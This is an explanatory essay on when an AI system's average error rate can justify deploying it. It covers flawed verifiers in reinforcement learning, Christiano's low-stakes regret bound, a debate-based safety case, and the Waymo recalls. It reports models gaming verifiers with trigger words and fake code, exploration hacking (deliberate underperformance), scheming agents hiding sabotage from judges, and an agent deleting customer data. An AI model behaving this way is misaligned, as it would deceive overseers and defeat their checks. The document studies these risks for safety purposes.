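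Reversing the feedback for a whole group of attempts at the same problem is a mild error. Training compares attempts within the group, so the reversal produces the exact opposite of the correct update. If this happens with probability p, the average update is the correct one multiplied by 1 − 2p. Reversing the feedback for individual attempts corrupts more of the comparisons. At a 10% rate, whole-group reversals leave 90% of groups unaffected, while individual reversals leave only 43% of groups of eight unaffected. In the experiment, whole-group reversals had almost no effect, while individual reversals at a 10% rate reduced performance by about two points, although the two-point figure comes from only two training runs.

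Results also vary between models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes work by Lv and colleagues in which a Qwen model trained with reversed rewards on 40% of the questions reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when the rewards were accurate. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when the researchers reversed 30%, even though J was still 0.4. This is a reason to be cautious about general tolerance figures, especially since 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

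### Labels that are wrong every time

In these experiments, the wrong rewards were chosen at random. An error in an answer key, by contrast, produces the same wrong feedback every time the question comes up. Zhu and Kang (2026) studied this case in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, using mathematics problems labeled with a model's wrong answers.

An earlier study found that a model trained on a dataset whose labels were supposedly all wrong did almost as well as one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang rechecked the dataset and found that at least 16% of the labels were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in others the checking program failed to recognise an equivalent form of the answer. After removing these problems, they trained the same model on about 12,800 wrong labels. It scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than a model trained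 on correct labels, and no higher than one rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. The gap grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

The wrong labels were especially harmful because they matched mistakes the model already tended to make. It earned more than twice as much reward from them as from correct labels. Methods that correct for known error rates didn't help, because they assume errors are random.

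Human mistakes had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from a popular dataset for translating questions into database queries and found errors in 372 of them. The five models they tested were 5 to 12 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

Other studies seem to show that label accuracy hardly matters. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen models generalised to new questions even after training on labels that were almost all wrong, while Llama models earned high rewards but generalised worse. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards.

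One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 55% of them, while a Llama model could do so for only 4%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, became unstable with random or wrong ones, and collapsed with inverted ones. Gupta and Joshi think it is still unsettled what caused the original gains, because another study found gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. Even so, improvement on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a model learned from its rewards.

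### When models learn to exploit a verifier

A model can also change how often a systematic error occurs by learning to produce or avoid whatever triggers it. Egashira and colleagues tested this on sums of long decimal numbers, where they could always check the true answer. They gave each otherwise accurate verifier a single flaw and used it to train two small models.

False negatives mostly slowed training. One verifier rejected every answer in English, so at first almost no right answer earned a reward. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to insert repeated words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

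False positives did more lasting damage:

- **Near misses.** One verifier accepted any answer close enough to the true one. After about 50 steps it was accepting almost everything, so the model had little reason to become more precise, and its accuracy levelled off.
- **"Certainly".** Another accepted any answer containing this word. The model began its answers with it and kept doing mostly correct arithmetic, but stopped improving at 64% accuracy, compared with 86% for an accurate verifier.
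- **"Python".** A third accepted any answer containing this word. The model learned to write imitation computer code followed by a made-up result, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. In a variation on the first flaw, the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the model did worse because training now pushed its answers steadily towards that side. For flaws triggered by wording, the outcome depended on how often the model already used the wording and whether answers that used it were more or less accurate than the rest. Wording that was rare and associated with wrong answers tended to disappear before the model could exploit it.

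Occasional accurate feedback helped in some cases. With a perfect verifier on one step in ten, models that would have levelled off mostly recovered. Preventing the "python" collapse took a perfect verifier on every second step. In most cases the model kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

The researchers planted these flaws, but Gupta and Joshi report similar failures with real verifiers. One language-model judge tended to approve answers that began with a phrase such as "Thought Process:", and 94% of the trained model's outputs became that phrase. With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

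Some false positives do not lead to this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines programming tests that accept some wrong programs because they check too few cases. The wrong programs look like genuine attempts to solve the problem and share no simple feature that a model could learn to copy. Gupta and Joshi report that these tests inflated the reward during training but did not change accuracy on new problems.

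Developers who measure a verifier's accuracy before training can therefore miss the main danger, which is that the model will learn to exploit the verifier's errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, and a language-model judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. J, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates, is about 0.9 for the checker and 0.5 for the judge. If the judge's errors were random, they would mainly slow training, but if the model can find out which wrong answers the judge accepts, training may teach it to produce only those.

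J can also change during training. One verifier without an answer key rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. For the strong model, J is positive only if the verifier accepts more than 83% of right answers.

A similar change can occur when a model produces its own labels by answering each question many times and treating the most common answer as correct. In one study in the survey, only 37% of these labels were right at first, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because most wrong answers differed from the wrong labels and so rightly received no reward. But this training also makes the model more likely to repeat its most common answers, whether or not they are right. In a longer run from another study, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in 260 steps while the average reward kept rising.

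### Learning from wrong-option labels

The wrong-option labels that Yin and colleagues used to estimate accuracy can also serve as a reward. Suppose an answer to a four-option question earns 1 if it avoids the option that an expert ruled out, and 0 otherwise. A right answer always earns 1, and a wrong answer does so two-thirds of the time, so the false negative rate is 0, the false positive rate is 67%, and J is one-third. With K options, J is 1/(K − 1). These rates are averages over questions. On any one question, the two wrong options that the expert did not rule out always earn as much as the right one, so the model has to learn the difference from other questions.

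Yin and colleagues used the labels to search automatically for better systems, not to train a model's weights. Two search programs, ADAS and AFlow, scored each candidate system on 88 or 120 questions. One version used the share of ruled-out options that the candidate avoided, and the other converted that share into an estimated accuracy. The table shows how the resulting systems did on separate test questions.

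| Test | ADAS, raw | ADAS, converted | AFlow, raw | AFlow, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate science) | 47.2% | 42.4% | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| MATH-MC (mathematics) | 88.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% | 86.8% |
| Medical Abstracts | 61.6% | 67.8% | 68.5% | 68.9% |

Yin and colleagues suggest that the conversion hurts on hard tests because it magnifies random variation. But it magnifies real differences between candidates just as much, so both scores rank candidates in the same order on the same labels. The gaps of four to six points for ADAS must come from how the search program reacts to the size of the numbers, or from chance. With 88 labels, the estimated accuracy of a GPQA system has a standard error of about 12 points, so chance could easily account for a large part of the gaps. The experiment shows that labels which never confirm a right answer can guide a search to a good system, but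 it is weak evidence about which version of the score is better.

### The low-stakes setting

Even if feedback is right on average, the model makes mistakes while it is still learning. In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a low-stakes setting in which those mistakes don't matter much. A few decisions can't do much damage there, so what matters is the system's average behavior over periods much longer than a round of data collection and retraining. The setting excludes, for example, AI systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people.

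The formal version has a model receive inputs x₁, x₂, … x_T and produce an output yₜ for each. It uses three further quantities:

- Uₜ(y) is the expected value of everything that happens if the model outputs y at step t and every later decision is aligned, meaning that it is what a model with the intended goals would do.
- ρ is the largest difference that any one decision can make to this value.
- k is the retraining delay, counted in decisions. Data from step t can influence the model by step t + k.

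The goal is to keep regret, the total value lost over T decisions compared with an aligned model, to at most the order of ρk√T. If ρ is 1 unit and k is 100, then, ignoring the constant factor, the bound is 100,000 units over a million decisions, or 0.1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it is a million units, or 0.01 per decision. The bound on the average loss shrinks towards zero as T grows, even though the bound on the total keeps growing.

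### Deriving the regret bound

Christiano's derivation takes the simplest case, where k is 1. Write yₜ* for the aligned output at step t.

1. If every decision were aligned, the total value would be U₁(y₁*). With the model's actual decisions, it is U_T(y_T). The regret is the first minus the second.
2. Uₜ(yₜ) already assumes that the next decision will be aligned, so it equals Uₜ₊₁(yₜ₊₁*).
3. The loss from the decision at step t is Uₜ(yₜ*) − Uₜ(yₜ). When we add up these losses, step 2 makes all the middle terms cancel, and the sum is exactly the regret. For instance, if perfect decisions would be worth 100 and the model's only two mistakes cost 2 and 1, the result is worth 97.
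4. Training can therefore treat each decision as a separate example. For sums of this kind, stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training in small steps, has a known regret bound of order ρ√T. Christiano expects a longer delay to change little in the argument, apart from the factor of k.

As with the random verifier errors, Step 4 can use an estimate of Uₜ that is right on average. But it needs two substantial assumptions.

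The bound's first assumption is that the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it forms a single bowl, so going downhill always leads towards the best model. The bound also compares the trained model with one fixed aligned model. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so for them the bound is a conjecture. Christiano argues that gradient descent's failure to find the best network hinders aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. This argument works only if an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one.

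The second assumption is that the objective is good. Nobody can compute Uₜ exactly, since the effects of a decision may take years to appear. Christiano settles for a model that does as well as an aligned one in expectation, given what people can know at the time. A systematic error in the objective is more serious. If it makes the model's decisions worse by 0.01 units on average, the loss grows in proportion to T instead of √T. In the example above, this loss equals the bound after 100 million decisions and is ten times the bound after 10 billion.

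### Why changes in the inputs stop mattering

An accuracy estimate applies only to inputs like those in the sample, but the regret bound holds wherever the inputs come from. If users start asking a new kind of question, the model may answer badly until data on those questions reaches it. In the example, this takes 100 decisions, and the loss over that period is at most 100 units. The model may need several more rounds of training to adapt fully, but the bound covers those losses too. The developer doesn't have to anticipate unusual cases, because the model can learn from them after they occur.

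The feedback has to be right on the new questions. One reader of Christiano's argument objected that this moves the problem of generalisation from the model to the training signal. If reviewers misjudge the new questions the way the raters misjudged asthma attacks, retraining will make the model worse.

### How far the setting describes real systems

Christiano points out that a situation can be unsafe even when each decision has low stakes. In a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps over thousands of days, an AI system could still do enormous harm if people could not understand what it was doing. Things could get worse through many small changes that nobody recognised as harmful. No single decision would violate the bound ρ. The objective would be at fault, because it would keep rewarding changes that it should have penalised.

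Christiano proposed the setting as a part of the alignment problem to solve first, leaving catastrophes for separate work. He did not mean it as a description of the world. The discussion that followed was partly about whether this is a good way to divide the problem. One suggested alternative was to assume the AI system is trying to maximise the true reward. Christiano replied that this is hard to define when a reward could extend to new situations in several reasonable ways, and that an assumption about the world is harder to exploit unfairly than one about the AI system. The reader who raised the objection about the training signal also wondered whether assuming low stakes might favour training methods that raise the stakes in practice.

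A later commenter went further and argued that existing techniques mostly solve the low-stakes problem. That seems premature, because the experiments with flawed verifiers show that ordinary training can amplify systematic errors. Bowkis and colleagues' argument about automated research concerns tasks where people may make such errors without noticing.

A tool that suggests wording for emails comes close to the setting, because its users lose little even if it makes thousands of poor suggestions before its developer retrains it. A medical chatbot doesn't qualify, because one wrong answer about an asthma attack can kill someone, which makes ρ large. Wide use also raises the stakes by increasing k. If a model answers ten million questions between updates and a mistake costs at most one dollar, losses can reach ten million dollars before the developer can correct a new fault. A safety case based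 on debate, which the next section covers, also depends on individual decisions having low stakes.

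## When an error rate is enough for deployment

Companies in industries such as nuclear power and aerospace write safety cases for dangerous systems. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025) outline one for an AI system that may be better at its work than the people supervising it. They argue that only a small share of the system's outputs are wrong and that so few errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome. They don't try to show that it never acts badly. They say the argument is not strong with current techniques, but it sets out the steps a developer would need to get from an average error rate to a decision to deploy.

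### The setting and the debate

The system does AI research inside the company that built it. One copy answers researchers' questions and cannot run code. Another copy, the main subject of the sketch, works in a data centre with no outside connection. Researchers send it a question, and it works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, then sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. Buhl and colleagues focus on the danger that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking data.

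The developer trains the agent through debate, a method that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. One model defends an answer by breaking it into subclaims, and another looks for a flaw. They keep breaking down one disputed subclaim until the dispute is simple enough for a person to judge. The winner gets the reward. For example, the second model might argue that a function in a long program returns the wrong value. The dispute could narrow to which version of a software library the company runs, which a person can look up without reading the program.

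The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has taught both debaters to play well, so that neither could do much better with a different strategy.
2. When both play this well, at most a share ε′ of the answers are wrong.
3. Once the system is in use, continued training keeps the error rate below ε, a slightly higher limit.
4. With an error rate of ε, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

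### How the first three claims could fail

The main threat to the first claim is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training never reinforces it. For instance, a critic might never use a certain good counterargument. Buhl and colleagues need evidence that the models are not giving up much reward this way, and they don't yet know how to get it. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform on purpose. These models then resisted reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks while still doing well on related ones. Because the researchers trained the models to do this, the experiment shows that exploration hacking can work but doesn't show that it arises on its own.

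For the second claim, the developer has no answer key. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an ideal process that would follow every possible argument and counterargument and ask a judge about each one. That process would take far too many resources to run. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers, and that the ideal process would usually be right.

Whether it would be right depends on the judges. Random mistakes should cancel out over training, but systematic ones won't. The sketch also uses simulated human judges, which may not respond to arguments as people do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gives reason for this concern, since the human judges in its experiment improved but the weaker AI judges did not.

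Debate could also lead judges to questions unlike any they have considered before. A reader raised this worry in the comments on the forum version of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Retraining a simulated judge would not help if the people it imitates are confused too. A member of the team replied that a debate protocol could report uncertainty when its questions differ too much from those that people usually get right. The system would then leave some questions unanswered, which is a serious drawback if competitors use systems that answer everything.

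The third claim relies on retraining. Every action the agent takes goes through a debate, and the developer regularly updates the model on the results. Before anyone uses a finished paper, a separately trained checker debates it several times, and the paper has to pass every time. As with other verifiers, repetition helps only if the mistakes are independent, so a paper that exploits a blind spot in the judges can still pass every time.

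### What prover-estimator debate proves

A defender can also win a debate with an obfuscated argument, which has a flaw that neither side can find. Suppose the defender says that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows the number isn't prime, but no known fast method finds its factors. The defender divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. If only one of these claims is false, the critic can't tell which, and will probably challenge a true one and lose.

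*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having the critic, now called the estimator, assign a probability that each subclaim is true. The defender, or prover, must then pick a subclaim and indicate whether the estimate is too high or too low. In the example, the estimator can give each of the 100 claims a 99% chance of being true. The prover can't identify the false claim either, so it can't find an estimate that is badly wrong, and it receives very little reward.

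The proof requires arguments to be stable, which means that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument has sensitivity σ if the conclusion has at most a chance σe of being wrong when each subclaim has at most a chance e of being wrong. For example, an argument might conclude that most studies of a drug support it because two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to change that conclusion, so σ is 4. If a conclusion depends on all of 100 steps being right, σ is 100.

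Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that when both players in a debate are close enough to their best play, the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5t of the questions correctly, where t is a small tolerance. The theorem requires that the prover can answer every subclaim that could come up and that its arguments are stable. Each condition can fail on at most a fraction t/σ^(d+1) of the questions, where d is the number of times the debate breaks a claim down. With t at 1%, σ at 4 and d at 3, the theorem guarantees more than 95% accuracy, but only if each condition holds on all but at most one in 25,600 questions.

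A prover with no stable argument for a true answer loses, so instability makes the method less useful rather than less safe. A bigger gap is that the theorem doesn't show that training will find these strategies. The proof constructs the estimator's strategy with a procedure that needs the right answers, so nobody can run it. The proof shows only that a strategy exists that needs little more computation than the prover's, and only if each step has few subclaims. The July 2026 version of the theorem corrects an error in an earlier one.

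This guarantee is marginal, so all the wrong answers could be on critical questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol with a guarantee for each question. The defender says which subclaims are true. If the conclusion is too sensitive to the subclaims, the critic points this out and the defender loses. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument.

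In the drug example, if most studies do not support the drug, the defender must have misreported at least a quarter of the studies it listed as supportive, so a claim picked at random from that list has at least a one-in-four chance of being false. If σ is 4 at each of three levels, one debate catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1 in 64, and about 190 debates catch it with 95% probability. Judging the whole argument, with 99 subclaims for every claim, would take almost a million judgments. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask the judges questions.

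A developer could use this method to check the most important outputs one at a time, which the average-case theorem does not allow. But an answer counts as wrong only if it conflicts with what the judges would say, so the protocol cannot catch a mistake that the judges share.

### From an error rate to harm

The fourth claim depends on Z, the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. For research sabotage, these actions might include faking a measurement, hiding a bug and misreporting a result, all without the checks catching them. Experts would estimate Z by working out how an attack could succeed.

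Buhl and colleagues treat every error as if it did as much harm as possible. The errors that survive training are the ones the judges miss, and the developer doesn't know where those are or what they would do. A scheming system would put its sabotage exactly where the judges miss errors. The developer therefore counts an accidental error towards Z the same as a deliberate one.

This is cautious about how bad each error is, but it doesn't account for how the errors are spread across runs. Suppose a run has 200 actions, ε is 1% and Z is 10. The agent then takes two bad actions per run on average. The table shows how often a run reaches ten bad actions under three error patterns with the same error rate.

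| Pattern of errors | Error rate | Chance that a run has ten or more |
|---|---|---|
| Each action goes wrong independently | 1% | 1 in 25,000 |
| One run in 100 is wrong throughout | 1% | 1 in 100 |
| One run in five has exactly ten errors | 1% | 1 in 5 |

The last row shows the worst possible pattern. In general, the chance of reaching Z in a run of n actions can be as high as nε/Z. To lower this limit to 1 in 25,000 without assuming anything about the pattern, the developer would need an ε of two in a million. By the 3/n rule, showing that ε is this low would take 1.5 million checks without an error.

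Buhl and colleagues suggest basing the calculation on a probability distribution over ε. Such a distribution could represent the second row by giving a 1% chance to a run in which every action is wrong. A single measured error rate is not enough to determine that distribution, because a random audit of scattered actions finds about as many errors whichever pattern the errors follow. Checking every action in 300 complete runs instead has about a 95% chance of including at least one run that is wrong throughout. Ruling out a bad run as rare as 1 in 25,000 would still take about 75,000 complete runs.

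Resetting the data centre is meant to stop errors in one run from adding to errors in the next. But the agent might interfere with the reset, or copies might coordinate without communicating because they are the same model. Training during deployment could also make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions to do the same harm. If Z fell from 10 to 5, the chance in the first row would rise from 1 in 25,000 to about 1 in 19. The argument is therefore very sensitive to Z, which experts would have to estimate largely by judgment.

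When losses vary in size, Buhl and colleagues use a limit on total loss over T decisions of the order of ρk√T + ρε′T, where ρ is the largest possible loss from one decision. The first term is the low-stakes bound from Christiano's *Low stakes alignment*, and the second comes from errors that debate fails to catch. As T grows, the limit per decision approaches ρε′. If ρ is one unit and ε′ is 1%, the system may keep losing 0.01 units per decision for as long as it runs, however often the developer retrains it. Deployment is worthwhile only if the average decision gains more than that.

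### When one error is enough

In a high-stakes setting, Z may be 1. With an ε of 1% and independent errors, a run of 200 actions would then have an 87% chance of causing an unacceptable outcome. Reducing that chance to 1 in 25,000 requires an error rate of about one in five million. Retraining no longer supports the third claim either, because the harm may be done before the developer can learn from the mistake. For example, a system that behaves well in training and badly in use could do the harm at its first opportunity.

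Buhl and colleagues hope to extend the argument in two ways. One is to apply debate and training to possible actions before the agent takes any of them. The agent would generate many candidate actions, each with an error rate of at most ε, which might let it reduce the overall risk. They say this might be enough to repair the third claim but would repair only part of the fourth.

How much a majority vote helps depends on whether the candidates' errors are independent. If they are, and each of five candidates is wrong 1% of the time, the majority will be wrong about once in 100,000 decisions. If the candidates all fail together, the majority will still be wrong 1% of the time. Buhl and colleagues give no evidence about which case is closer to the truth.

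They also hope that the evidence for the first two claims would support more than an error rate. A method for finding situations in which a model behaves badly could help prevent exploration hacking and reveal dangers before deployment. They think proof of a low error rate should make people more confident that the system has the intended goals. They suggest that people may make fewer mistakes about severe errors than mild ones, in which case the remaining errors would do little harm.

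The method for finding bad situations seems the more promising part, because it would provide direct evidence about the cases that matter. The low error rate is weaker evidence of good goals, since a strategic system that saved its errors for rare opportunities could have the same rate. The suggestion about severity is plausible for obvious dangers but less so for others, because training on approval leaves the errors that reviewers find convincing, and these can be severe. Buhl and colleagues say they are far from confident in either hope.

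### Conditions for relying on an average

The sketch and the failures in earlier sections suggest five conditions under which an error rate can justify deployment:

- The system makes many similar decisions, so that the total loss will be close to the expected loss.
- Each loss is limited, and people can reverse it or absorb it. It should take many more errors to cause serious harm than the system is likely to make before someone intervenes.
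- Errors do not coordinate, whether through a shared flaw, a common trigger or deliberate strategy.
- The inputs stay similar to those on which the developer measured the error rate, or change slowly enough for retraining to keep up.
- Someone keeps measuring the error rate in use and can restrict or stop the system if it rises.

The last condition is standard practice in safety engineering. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI safety cases that concentrate on the moment of deployment. They point out that aerospace engineers base the safety case for an aircraft on decisions made throughout its development, as well as on tests, and keep reassessing the risks until it goes out of service. The debate sketch partly follows this practice because it relies on how the developer trains the system and continues to monitor it.

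A deployment doesn't have to meet all five conditions perfectly. An operator may accept a fault that affects every copy of a system at once if people can easily undo the damage, but even a small chance of such a fault may be too much if it could kill someone.

### Code changes at one company

At a company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), AI-written software comes close to meeting the conditions. The company had told its developers to double their output with AI. Developers submit each code change as a pull request, which others can review before merging it into the main program. If a merged change causes trouble, a developer can usually revert it.

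After the order, the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Merge and revert rates stayed stable. The researchers estimate that at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer submitted 1.8 times as many pull requests but only 1.4 times as many reverts. The company merged AI-written changes as often as others, even though they were about 56% longer.

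An average is a reasonable basis for deciding whether developers should use AI for this work because the company makes many similar changes, most mistakes are easy to undo, and it can track the revert rate from week to week. The evidence is weaker for mistakes that nobody notices. A security flaw can sit in a program for years without anyone reverting it, and if similar models write and review the code, they may miss the same flaws.

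People may also be checking changes less closely. In another collection of pull requests, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen by about half since early 2024, including on changes with no sign of AI use. The code may have become cleaner or the reviews more superficial, and the comment count doesn't show which. A company that relies on its revert rate should therefore also have experts thoroughly examine a random sample of merged changes.

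The conditions depend on both the model and how a company uses it. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that in April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted three months of customer data at the software company PocketOS in nine seconds. An agent that proposes changes for review has a high Z. If the same agent can delete live data and nobody has kept a separate backup, Z is 1, and a low revert rate on its earlier work does not protect the company.

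### Robotaxis and school buses

Waymo's driverless taxis also make a huge number of similar decisions, but around school buses they don't meet most of the other conditions. US drivers generally have to stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus.

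The news led the school district in Austin, Texas, to review footage from its buses. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall* reports that the district found 20 cases since the start of the school year in August, some with children getting on or off. Waymo identified a software fault that could make a car slow down or stop for a bus and then drive on. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the recall covered software released from 20 August 2025 until a new version on 5 November. Every car running the affected software could make the same mistake, so the errors were not independent.

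Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November and said it believed they now did better than human drivers in these situations. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district told NHTSA about five more incidents that month after the update. These incidents show that the update had not removed the problem. They don't refute Waymo's comparison, because human drivers also pass stopped buses and nobody has reported how many buses the cars met.

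In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining further incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that, according to the regulator, most of the reported incidents came after the November 2025 update. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, but a single collision could kill a child, which no later update could undo.

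The inputs were not stable either. Cars meet stopped school buses mainly on school days and at certain hours, so an error rate averaged over all driving would barely reflect them. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because of errors in other unusual situations: they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California had barred the cars from its freeways a few days before the recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

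Waymo's cars may still be safer than human drivers on average, which would be a good reason to let them operate in general but would not settle whether they should drive near schools while children are boarding buses. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating while students travel to and from school, which would have avoided most of these encounters and left the service running for the rest of the day. A district spokesperson said that Waymo disagreed with the district's risk assessment and refused (Community Impact, *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses*, 2025). The incidents since then support the district's request.
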